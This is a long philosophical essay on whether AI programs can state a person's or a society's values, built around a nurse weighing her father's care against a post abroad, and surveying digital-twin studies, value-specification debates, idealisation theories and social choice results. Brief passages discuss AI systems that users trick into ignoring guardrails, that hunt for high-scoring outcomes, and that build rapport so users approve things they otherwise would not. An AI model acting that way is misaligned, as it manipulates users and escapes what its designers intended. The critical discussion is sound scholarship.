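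This evidence is limited because many of the 164 outcomes concern consumer choices or reactions to technology rather than values, and newer models or better methods may do better. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It tested how well several models predict people's personality traits, partly from texts those people had written. Many stayed close to the population's typical scores or to their own default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

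### Five readers of the same text

Even a model that predicted how strongly Mara endorses "loyalty" could be wrong about what she takes loyalty to be. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of difference on a very small scale. They asked five computer science students to label the values expressed in 50 of the explanations that residents of Súdwest-Fryslân had written about energy policy, using 20 categories based on Schwartz's theory. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students scored 0.014 for values and 0.514 for the topics of the texts.

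The researchers then asked a fairly small language model to predict each student's labels. They scored it by F1, which also runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that were right with the share of the student's labels that the model found. With no information about the student, the model averaged 0.217. When they added the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic that the student had seen in that text and in nine similar ones, it averaged 0.351. None of these four kinds of information helped on its own, and adding more than nine similar texts brought no further improvement. The highest score for any student was 0.444, for the one who knew most about value theory.

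The improvement may not come from information about the particular student. The model also received a student's description of the text it was labelling, and any student's description might have helped. Dobrinoiu and colleagues could have checked this by giving the model a different student's descriptions, but they did not do so in any of their 21 settings. The experiment also concerned the values that students saw in other people's writing, not the students' own values.

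The near-absence of agreement is more interesting, because Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument starts from the fact that people agree about new cases. If five similar people can't agree on which texts express a value, there may be no shared pattern for a computer to learn, though each person may have their own. The categories may also have been too vague or too many for the students to use consistently. Asking the same students to label the texts again a month later would help separate these explanations. If each student repeated their earlier labels, their interpretations would be different but stable, and the program would need to learn each student's separately.

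### Have language models solved the specification of values?

AI researchers have had their own version of the dispute about codes. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The man has a device that brings about whatever outcome he specifies, but it doesn't understand English, so he specifies that she should be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction covers one more case, until the wish becomes a table of his judgements about everything that could happen. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

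Yudkowsky and McDowell agree that no short list of rules can capture evaluative judgement, but they disagree about whether any code can. Yudkowsky says that because a brain is finite, some finite but very long description must contain all the judgements its owner would make.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones, and expected it to be hard to obtain. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made the problem much easier than they expected, because anyone can now describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and usually get a sensible answer. He argued that people can use these judgements,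 and that they are nearly as reliable as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI thought advanced AI would fail to understand them.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a very intelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get it into the machine's preferences, not just its predictions. One reader summarized Barnett's position as saying that a very short specification, a line of code that asks GPT what is good, is now enough. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone would lack the context and be too slow to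 consult about every decision, whereas designers could build a language model into the system that decides.

Another commenter argued that better models make every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so what matters is whether good goals have become easier to specify relative to bad ones. Vojta Kovařík granted that current models care about our preferences in some sense, but doubted that this would remain true of much more powerful systems that search hard for ways to score well. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could build models that users could not trick into ignoring their guardrails.

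Much of this concerns whether an AI system would act on human values, not whether it can formulate them. A program could state Mara's values accurately without caring about her. On whether AI can formulate values, Barnett is right about a good deal. Nobody now has to write out that a rescued mother should be alive, because a language model can supply that and thousands of similar judgements. But his standard is the judgement of ordinary people, and the studies of digital twins suggest that a model can come close to it while capturing little of how one person differs from the rest.

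Barnett also calls the model's judgements legible, because it will give one whenever someone asks, but people can read each verdict without seeing the pattern behind them. Wittgenstein's teacher could have read every number his pupil wrote up to 1,000 without discovering that they understood the rule differently. This strengthens Kovařík's worry, because a system that searches for the highest-rated outcome may find one unlike any that people have checked. A year later, Barnett wrote that he had not changed his mind, but he restated his main point as a claim that current language models usually do what their users mean and do not take instructions with disastrous literalness. That would be enough to make Mara's program useful to her, because it only gives her its verdicts, and she can reject any that seem wrong before she answers the hospital.

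## From what people value to what should guide a decision

A verdict can seem wrong to Mara because the program has misjudged her or because she is mistaken. According to the correction premise, there is a defensible way to deal with her mistakes. But before anyone corrects her values, we need to know why even an accurate record of them should guide a decision.

### What Hume's gap shows

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume observed that writers on morality spend a while describing how things are, then suddenly start saying how they ought to be. He thought this step needed a reason. Philosophers usually draw the lesson that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what someone ought to do. Suppose the program has established a fact about Mara:

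1. Mara cares more about staying near her father than about anything the post offers.

It doesn't follow that she should stay. Someone who thinks she owes her skills to the patients abroad can accept this fact and still think she should go. The conclusion does follow if we add another premise:

2. In a decision mainly about her own life, a person should do what she cares about most.

No study of Mara could establish this premise, because it isn't a claim about her. But most people accept something like it as part of respecting one another's aims, and doctors and lawyers rely on it every day. Because of Hume's gap, a record of values can't guide anyone without a further premise, but the record may still be accurate and the premise may still be easy to defend. The premise doesn't extend to a misanthrope's wish that other people suffer, since that wish isn't mainly about his own life.

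*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that a fixed statement of values cannot keep an AI system reliably aligned, for three reasons. These are Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", Berlin's point that values share no common scale, and the way concepts such as consent change as AI changes the world. On Hume's gap, Spizzirri argues that a choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that more behavioural data can never resolve this because what someone chose is logically distinct from what ought to be chosen.

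This argument treats two problems as one. The first is whether Mara chose from conviction or conformity. That is a factual question of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann studied, and her own explanation might help answer it. The second is Hume's gap. Even if we knew that she chose from conviction, we would still need premise 2 to conclude that she should get what she chose.

Spizzirri argues that designers can't close the gap by assuming a moral framework and using data to fill in the details, because assuming that people have a utility function is already a moral commitment presented as a modelling choice. His objection to utility functions is reasonable, but premise 2 is openly moral and doesn't require one. Hume's observation requires only that such a premise be stated where people can dispute it. Spizzirri's own alternative, a system that continually revises its values through contact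 with people, also needs a moral premise, and he admits that it doesn't close the gap either.

His conclusion is narrower than the argument suggests. In the April 2026 revision of the paper, first published in 2025, he says the trouble starts when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. He still holds that human values resist consistent formalisation, but he doesn't claim that they cannot be formally represented at all. His warning against fixed specifications is good advice in Mara's case, but the reason has little to do with Hume. She may change, so a hospital shouldn't rely on this year's record in ten years' time.

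### What a better-informed person would want

Premise 2 also leaves open whether Mara's mistaken concerns count. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives some easy cases. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink what is in a glass once he learns that it is poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged no longer does after learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Full-information theories generalise from such cases, making what is good for a person depend on what she would want if she knew everything relevant. This is a form of idealisation, which replaces what someone values now with what they would value under better conditions.

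The philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids. Railton asks what the informed person would want for the uninformed one, because their needs differ. A Mara who knew everything would have no use for a guidebook to the new country, but she would want the actual Mara to buy one. David Lewis's ideal conditions put more weight on imagination. Mara would have to picture life abroad and her father's evenings alone as fully as she could, then see what she desired to desire.

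In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B gets him what he wants.

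In harder cases, according to Yudkowsky, the extrapolation may lead to many different results, the wishes may contradict one another, or the result may be so far from what the person wants now that it would be very hard to explain to her. Mara would understand at once if told that a neighbour could look in on her father, but not if told that a wiser Mara would stop caring about him. Yudkowsky wanted the system to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but he did not provide a way to compute those wishes.

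### Objections to the ideal adviser

David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that people's attitudes determine what is valuable should idealise those attitudes. A flat battery can make a watch wrong only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch displays. But if Mara's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, it is unclear why her informed attitudes should count for more than her present ones. The answer is easy when she is mistaken about how to get what she already wants, as Fred was, but much harder when better information would change what she wants for its own sake.

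Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the informed person has to know what each is like from the inside. But in one of his examples, not knowing many of the alternatives is part of what an Amish life is like, and someone who has lived all the alternatives can't experience that. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all her memories at the end, she would remember having judged the lives from several points of view, with no guarantee that those judgements would be consistent.

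A defender can accept less than perfect knowledge, since people routinely make rough comparisons between lives. If several well-informed versions of Mara disagreed, the program could leave the lives unranked.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and raises two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, a person may not care what her adviser wants. For example, a person without empathy may hurt her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but the person may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. Second, no single adviser could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity, because each takes a particular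 kind of person to appreciate. Someone who could become either kind would have no stable personality from which to prefer one life.

Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply only to theories that require complete information. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. A program could help Mara meet that standard by checking her facts and suggesting that she decide on a calm day. Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, so they cannot properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies that those motives can include personal ideals. That would let a program count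 Mara's wish to become a better nurse, even if she doesn't yet enjoy studying.

Carlsmith (2021) had long treated idealisation as his best guess about what makes things valuable, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he doubts that it can provide a single authoritative answer. He imagines a robot whose goal is written in one part of its program. Engineers could idealise the robot by making it much better informed while holding the goal fixed, but they wouldn't need to, because they could just read the goal. People have no such goal to read, and the procedure that idealises them helps create the values it produces, so the choice of procedure matters a great deal.

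Suppose a novel contains no false claims or bad arguments but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Someone who values altruism can predict that she would be glad to have read it. This doesn't tell her whether the book would show her something or corrupt her. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure and finds problems with each. Here they are, applied to Mara:

| Basis for choosing the procedure | Problem |
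|---|---|
| Something independent of Mara's attitudes, such as full information | Complete information would not determine how she should weigh her father against her work |
| Her present views about how to reflect | Those views may conflict, and she could never correct a mistake in them |
| The views she would have after reflecting | Almost any procedure could pass, because brainwashing can make people approve of it |

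These problems matter less where different procedures agree. Carlsmith thinks that almost none of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may choose to follow. A reader of the essay proposed taking small steps, with the person approving each one before the next, and Carlsmith agreed this is a reasonable rule of thumb. The rule suits Mara's program well, because she can stop as soon as the program's suggestions no longer make sense to her.

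### The same commitments in a different order

Stuart Armstrong has outlined a procedure for turning one person's conflicting values into a single function without first imagining an ideal version of that person. He doesn't expect it to be elegant. He thinks that elegant theories tend to leave out most of what people care about, so he aims for a result that is merely adequate. The computer estimates how strongly someone holds each value, and how far that value counts for or against each possible goal, from −1 to 1. It then calculates:

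strength of a goal = Σ (weight of value × support for the goal), or 0 if the sum is negative

The minimum of zero prevents one wish from turning another into its opposite. If someone wants to be slim but also wants to stop worrying about her weight, the second wish can cancel the first, but it should not produce a wish to be fat.

People have no settled view on many questions. In Armstrong's example, someone who has never thought about liposuction might oppose it after hearing it called cheating for lazy people, or favour it after hearing it called a shortcut for efficient people. Armstrong would average the views this person might form across possible futures in which nobody unduly influences the person. He admits that defining those futures is vitally important and that he has not done it.

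Values can also count against other values, and then the order of reflection can matter. Suppose Mara has two commitments:

- I owe my father my company, because he gave up his own plans to bring me up.
- Nobody has to repay a sacrifice she never asked for.

If she starts with her father, she remembers the jobs he turned down and concludes that she owes him. This gives her a counterexample to the general principle, so she limits the principle to favours from strangers. If she starts with the principle, she thinks of a friend whose parents used their sacrifices to keep her in the family shop, and decides that the principle has no exceptions. She then dismisses her sense of debt to her father as guilt, though she still loves him. She knows the same facts either way. Both results are consistent, and in both cases she thinks she has corrected an error.

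Armstrong's procedure would handle such a case by taking the values in every possible order. In each order, the computer adjusts each value's weight according to how much the earlier values support or oppose it. Suppose the debt has a weight of 6, the principle has a weight of 5, and each counts fully against the other.

| Order | Weight of the debt | Weight of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 6 | 0 (5 − 6, raised to the minimum) |
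| Principle first | 1 (6 − 5) | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The average doesn't depend on the order, but Mara wouldn't reach it in either order. Armstrong notices a similar problem with his averages over possible futures. If someone will end up giving a value a weight of either 0 or 10, the computer may use 5, which will be wrong whatever happens. If the person also wants her later values to match the computer's figure, the system has an incentive to push her towards 5.

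Armstrong would let people's views about how to resolve conflicts change parts of the procedure. Spizzirri objects to such proposals in general because these views are values too and can conflict, so someone eventually has to make an arbitrary choice. Armstrong openly accepts some arbitrary choices. That may be tolerable when they make little difference, but here they determine whether Mara thinks she owes her father anything. The program would do better to show her both lines of thought than to average them.

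### Reflective equilibrium as a computer model

Mara was adjusting a principle to fit a case, or a case to fit a principle. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach when they have gone back and forth in this way until their principles and judgements agree. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the process into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). The model contains a set of sentences, the logical relations between them, and a person's initial commitments to some of them. It scores any combination of principles and commitments like this:

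score = a × account + b × systematicity + c × faithfulness

Account measures how well the principles imply the person's current commitments. Systematicity measures how much follows from how few principles, and faithfulness measures how closely the current commitments match the initial ones. The numbers a, b and c set the importance of each. The computer then proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses the principles that best combine account and systematicity.
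2. It keeps those principles and chooses the commitments that best combine account and faithfulness.
3. It repeats both steps until nothing changes, choosing at random when options tie.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun ran the model on a small example with seven sentences and their negations. The process reached stable results, so the idea of reflective equilibrium is at least precise enough to compute. But people who start with different commitments can still end up disagreeing. Andreas Freivogel studied this more systematically in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023). His simulations did not lead to a unique result, but the simulated people agreed more at the end than at the beginning.

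This supports a limited version of the correction premise. Reflection can reduce disagreement and remove inconsistencies without selecting one correct set of values. The simulations also take the logical relations between sentences as given, but people often disagree about those relations, for example about whether loyalty implies staying.

Carlsmith also asks which version of reflective equilibrium should count, and in particular how much weight simplicity should have against intuition. The model makes this question more concrete, because someone has to choose a, b and c. If b is large, Mara will probably end up with one simple principle about debts, and if c is large, she may keep both commitments and add an exception. Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories if such theories predict well, but nothing comparable could show that Mara's simpler values are the right ones. A program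 could at least run the process many times, with different settings and starting points, and show her which commitments nearly always survive. Her wish that someone look after her father probably would, since neither line of thought gave her a reason to abandon it.

### Making up one's mind

Suppose every setting gave the same result, and the program could predict with near certainty that Mara would decide to stay. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) suggests that this prediction still couldn't replace her own decision about what to care about. When we ask someone whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky, not into her own mind. If we ask Mara whether her father matters more to her than her training, she likewise thinks about her father and the training. Her answer is partly a decision, and she has a special authority over it because the decision is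 hers, even if she isn't an unusually good observer of herself.

Moran contrasts this with a therapy patient who accepts, on her therapist's evidence, that she feels betrayed, but doesn't judge that anyone has betrayed her. She knows about the feeling much as she might know about someone else's. If Mara accepted the program's prediction in that way, she would have learned something about herself without making up her mind. The prediction that she will stay also isn't a reason to stay, because it contains no information about whether her father needs her.

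This helps explain why, as Armstrong mentions, many people would reject a machine's account of their values on principle. Some would be stubborn, but others would object that the machine had claimed to discover something that was theirs to decide. Carlsmith makes a related point about a friend who worried that his idealised self might turn out to be evil. The friend could refuse to follow that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is only another fact for him to respond to.

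Moran's point does not imply that people are infallible about themselves. Mara may sincerely decide that she owes her father nothing and then find herself unable to sign the contract. Her father might have predicted this better than she did. Predictions can also help people decide. A gambler who has resolved to stop should take his past relapses into account and avoid the casino, but predicting a relapse doesn't settle whether he should gamble. Where Mara already has a settled value, the program can describe it accurately without her permission. The objection is strongest where she hasn't yet decided something, such as how much of her career to give up.

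### When endorsement is enough

A designer can accept all this and treat the formulation as a proposal. The program gives Mara a draft with the reasons behind it, and she accepts it, changes it or rejects it. If she accepts the draft because she finds the reasons good, she has made up her own mind with the program's help. She also supplies the moral premise needed to bridge Hume's gap when she decides to act on what the draft describes.

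However, her acceptance is weaker evidence of accuracy if the program is good at getting people to agree, and the experiments on choice blindness and persuasion give reason to worry that it is. Suppose 90% of people accept an accurate description of their values and 70% accept a well-written inaccurate one. If Mara's draft had a 50% chance of being accurate before she accepted it, her acceptance raises that chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. If only 10% accepted inaccurate descriptions, it would rise to 90%. Designers could estimate these rates by giving volunteers a mixture of accurate and deliberately altered descriptions, and could tell them afterwards which were which.

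That test doesn't help when Mara is settling a value for the first time, so we have to look at how the program influenced her. Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. A program that could have talked Mara into going as easily as into staying has probably not shown her a good reason for either. But she would have become attached to almost any town she grew up in, and few people would call that attachment illegitimate. And some manipulation works only because of its content, as the novel might. So the fact that persuasion would have worked regardless of its content is a useful warning sign of manipulation, but not a definition of it.

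Spizzirri describes how people can approve of something explicitly but not freely. An AI assistant might build a rapport with its users because trusting users are easier to assist. The users might then agree to things they would never have approved without that relationship, although nobody forced them. Mara could endorse her draft in the same way after weeks of friendly conversation with the program.

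Several precautions would make her endorsement more trustworthy. Another program, or a friend, could make the best case for a rival draft. Mara could wait a few days and then write down what matters to her without looking at either draft. Whoever runs the program should gain nothing from her answer, which rules out the hospital that wants to hire her. She would still be influenced, but so are people who take advice from friends. If she still stands by the draft, she has good reason to use it in decisions about her own life. Her endorsement would not give the program the same authority over her father, who may have his own view of what she owes him.

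## What it means for a society to have values

Mara's father may think she owes him nothing, while her neighbours think she owes him a great deal. If the town council wants a program to state what the town values in the care of old people, it first has to decide what would make such a statement true. People use the phrase "a society's values" in at least four ways, and a town can have a value in one sense but not in another.

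### Four things the phrase can mean

| "The town values care of the old" | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Its inhabitants rate such care highly on average | A representative survey |
| Nearly everyone values it and knows that the others do | People's own views, and what they believe about other people's views |
| The town has committed itself to it as a body | Its decisions, the reasons it gave, and the rules about who may decide in its name |
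| Its laws, budgets and prices favour it | Laws, spending, wages and prices, and the alternatives people had |

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked samples of adults in about a hundred countries how important family, work or religion is in their lives. Researchers often compare the national averages, but an average can misdescribe everyone it covers. If half the people in a town rate care of the old at 10 and the other half rate it at 2, the average is 6, which nobody chose.

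A value is shared only if people hold it and know that others do too. Otherwise they can't appeal to it when they deal with one another. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men became more willing to help their wives look for work. Publishing an accurate record of private values can therefore turn them into shared ones.

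The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. In *Modelling Collective Belief* (1987), she describes a poetry group that settles on an interpretation of a line. Each member may privately doubt it, but they have jointly committed themselves to it, and anyone who later contradicts it without explanation can expect a rebuke. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents, because they form judgements and goals by an organised procedure and act on them fairly consistently. Mara's town council could meet that standard, but the town's inhabitants might not, since they may never have committed themselves to anything together.

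Laws and prices can conflict with all of this. If Mara's country gives people no leave to look after a parent and pays carers less than warehouse workers, someone might conclude that it values care very little, whatever its citizens say in surveys. But this also infers values from behaviour. The law may have survived because nobody got round to changing it, and the wages may be low because many people can do the work. Prices also depend on what people can afford. A family that would pay 20 a day for a carer may care as much about its grandmother as a richer family that would pay 50.

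The aggregation premise matters most for averages and commitments, because both require some way of combining the views of people who disagree. It matters less for values that everyone already shares.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose the council can pay relatives who look after someone, send carers to people's homes, or build a care home. Three people rank the options:

| | First | Second | Third |
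|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Payments | Home visits | Care home |
| Her father | Home visits | Care home | Payments |
| A taxpayer | Care home | Payments | Home visits |

Two of the three prefer payments to home visits, two prefer home visits to a care home, and two prefer a care home to payments. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a circle. If the council puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result.

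Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that replacing majority voting with a better rule can't remove every difficulty of this kind. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking, and showed that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
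- The result's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning nobody whose preferences the result always follows.

Arrow ruled out a method that succeeds whatever views people hold, but a society can still have a ranking in some cases. If most people in the town agreed, majority voting might work well. A designer who still wants a method has to drop at least one of Arrow's conditions.

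| What the designer gives up | What then works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covering every possible set of rankings | Majority voting, if the options form a line, such as from low to high spending, and everyone prefers options nearer their favourite | It can fail when people disagree about several things at once |
| Looking at only two options at a time | Giving points for each place in a ranking | The result for two options can depend on a third |
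| A complete ranking | Ranking one option above another only if nobody disagrees | Nearly every disputed question stays open |
| Using only rankings | Adding up how strongly people feel | Someone has to compare the strength of different people's feelings |

A drawback of a points system is that the result between two options can depend on where people rank a third. Suppose three councillors rank home visits first, payments second and the care home third, while two others rank payments first, the care home second and home visits third. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, payments beat home visits by 7 to 6. If those two councillors move the care home to last place, home visits win by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about home visits and payments. Anyone who wants payments to win therefore has a reason to overstate how much they like the care home.

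### Adding up utilities

Adding up people's utilities would avoid Arrow's result, because it uses more than rankings. But each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. Suppose Mara's utility for payments is 10 higher than her utility for home visits, and her father's utility for home visits is 8 higher than his for payments, so the sum favours payments. Doubling all her father's numbers would give an equally accurate description of his preferences, but the sum would then favour home visits by 16 to 10.

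A program could give everyone's worst option 0 and best option 100. This produces definite totals, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. A man who will lose his home if the vote goes the wrong way would count for no more than a man who will lose a parking space. To correct this, someone must judge that one person's loss is greater than the other's. People make such judgements all the time, and most would agree that losing a home is worse.

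John Harsanyi seemed to offer a way to derive the sum without assuming it. His 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* starts from three assumptions, here in a slightly strengthened form. Each person's preferences between gambles meet the conditions of utility theory. Society's preferences meet them too. And if nobody prefers the second of two gambles and somebody prefers the first, society prefers the first, while if everyone is indifferent, so is society. It follows that, apart from a constant:

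society's utility = Σ (weight of person × that person's utility)

Philosophers and economists accept the mathematics but disagree about whether it supports utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being. The theorem allows any positive weights, so it doesn't show that Mara and her father should count equally. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark also objected that the utilities represent preferences between gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and people are cautious enough to accept a certain 25 in place of an even chance of 0 or 100. Their utilities for 0, 25 and 100 could then be 0, 5 and 10. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 for two people at 25 and also 10 for one person at 100 and one at 0, so the two cases rank equally. But total well-being is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so a utilitarian would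 choose the second.

John Broome answers in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may have no scale of well-being separate from the way people weigh gains against risks. If that weighing gives amounts of well-being their meaning, the objection disappears. I find the objection stronger than this answer, because we can apparently understand the claim that a cautious person gives up well-being on average to avoid risk. On Broome's view, that claim would make little sense.

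In 1967, Peter Diamond challenged the assumption about society's preferences. Suppose Mara's father and a neighbour need the same place in a care home equally badly. By Harsanyi's sum, giving it to the neighbour outright is as good as drawing lots, but drawing lots seems fairer. A defender of the sum can count losing without having had a chance as a worse outcome than losing a fair draw. The sum then favours drawing lots, but the program must record how people were treated as well as who got the place.

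Harsanyi's assumptions also require everyone to agree on the probabilities. Mara may support payments because she expects many relatives to claim them, and the taxpayer may support them because he expects hardly anyone to. Their expectations can't both be right, so they will stop agreeing once they learn how many people claim. A program that inferred a common value from their agreement would be wrong, because the agreement depends on their different beliefs.

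### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Councils also have to give reasons. Suppose three members of a committee consider whether the town owes its old people care at home (p) and whether it can afford that care (q). They agree that the town should pay for it only if both p and q are true.

| | p: the town owes it | q: the town can afford it | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
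| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee that votes by majority on each question can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q", even when every member's views are consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent judgements if it accepts any consistent views from the members, treats the members equally, and decides every question by the same method, using only the members' answers to that question.

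The committee can again avoid the contradiction by giving something up. If it voted only on p and q and drew the conclusion from the results, it would pay for care that two of its three members think it shouldn't pay for. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would refuse to pay but couldn't give the public a reason, since most members accept p and most accept q. Requiring more than two-thirds support for every judgement would prevent the contradiction, but here the committee would reach no view on any of the three questions. It could also let a doctor decide p and an accountant decide q, but then not everyone would have an equal say.

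List and Pettit conclude that a group can have commitments that a poll of its members on each question wouldn't reveal. A committee may accept p in January and q in March, then have to decide in June whether to pay for care. To stand by its earlier decisions, it must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. A program that polled the three members in June would report that the committee opposes paying, whereas a program that read the minutes would report that it is committed to paying. Each report would be correct in one sense of what the committee values, so the council has to say which of the four meanings it has in mind.

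### Several value systems instead of one

A program can avoid some of these difficulties by not reducing the town to a single ranking. The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, like the later version that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested on artificial firefighters and drivers, gives everyone the same meaning for each value but sorts people into groups with different weights. Two measures determine how good such a description is. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's weights fit, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar sets of weights disagree. The program looks for a high value of:

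conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

Adding groups usually improves the fit but makes the groups more alike, so the formula is meant to find a compromise.

The researchers tried this 2025 method on a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers, not the travellers, decided which three values were involved: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter interval. In the 28% of cases where that test gave no answer, they let the program determine comfort without this constraint.

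A single set of weights fitted 80.7% of the choices, with almost all the weight on comfort, possibly because the program had used its freedom in those cases. Three sets fitted 84.5%. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Largest weight | Choices fitted | Purpose of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% on business, against 9% of all travellers |
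| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 79.7% | 23% on business |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 | 81.6% | 16% shopping, against 8% of all travellers |

The program had no information about why people were travelling, so the differences in purpose are some evidence that the groups are real. But they may be groups of trips rather than of people. Someone travelling for work may choose the fastest train because her employer is paying, and choose the cheapest when she goes shopping. The survey recorded only one purpose for each traveller, so it can't show whether the same person would change groups on a different trip.

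The researchers also partly determined the number of groups. The program always used as many groups as they allowed, up to 12. Two groups scored best on their formula, but they preferred three because two groups fitted only 81.5% of the choices, hardly more than one group did.

Fixing the definitions of the values had an even larger effect. When the researchers let the program depart from their definitions, a single set of weights fitted 89.5% of the choices, more than three sets did under the strict definitions. A single model that ignored the three values fitted 96.4%. Flexible models can fit old choices too closely, so these figures don't show that the travellers all had the same values. But some of the apparent disagreement between groups may have arisen because the definitions didn't match what the travellers cared about.

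For a journey planner, three value systems may be enough, since it can offer each group different routes. Mara's council has only one budget for care, so it would still have to combine the groups' values or choose between them. Describing the three systems would at least show councillors which groups a proposal would disappoint.

### Knowledge that no planner has

All these methods start from people's rankings, utilities or judgements. An objection from economics is that nobody could collect them. It comes from a debate about socialism that began in 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could not allocate resources sensibly without market prices for machines and materials. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus.

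Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that such proposals assume information no planner has. The relevant knowledge is scattered among people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. It includes local facts, such as which machine is standing idle, and how much people's aims matter to them. Hayek used tin to show how prices help. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. In Mara's town, a shortage of carers would raise their wages, and each family would decide whether to pay more, ask a cousin or do without. Mara would take into account that her father hates having strangers in his kitchen, which a council would not know.

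Lange returned to the subject in an essay published in 1967, after his death, in which he suggested putting the equations for the whole economy into a computer and called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell developed a more detailed plan in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They argued that each product needs only a small fraction of all the others as inputs, so computers could calculate a consistent production plan even for millions of products. For consumer goods, they kept a kind of market. People would spend credits earned by working, shops would adjust prices until goods sold out, and planners would produce more of whatever sold for more than the labour it took to make. The computer would therefore calculate how to make goods, using shoppers' purchases as the evidence of what people want. This is a good answer to Hayek on production,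 but Cockshott and Cottrell largely accept his point that people have to supply the information about their values by choosing.

The scattered knowledge Hayek described exists somewhere, so a planner with perfect access to everyone's mind could in principle have it. James Buchanan's *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982) went further, denying that people have finished utility functions before they choose. An economist can describe a person's past choices as if they maximised a function, but that function came into being as the person chose. Participants "do not know until they enter the process what their own choices will be", so even an omniscient designer could not know them unless people lacked free will. Buchanan therefore saw the market's result as whatever emerges from people's free exchanges, not as a best result that someone might also have found by other means.

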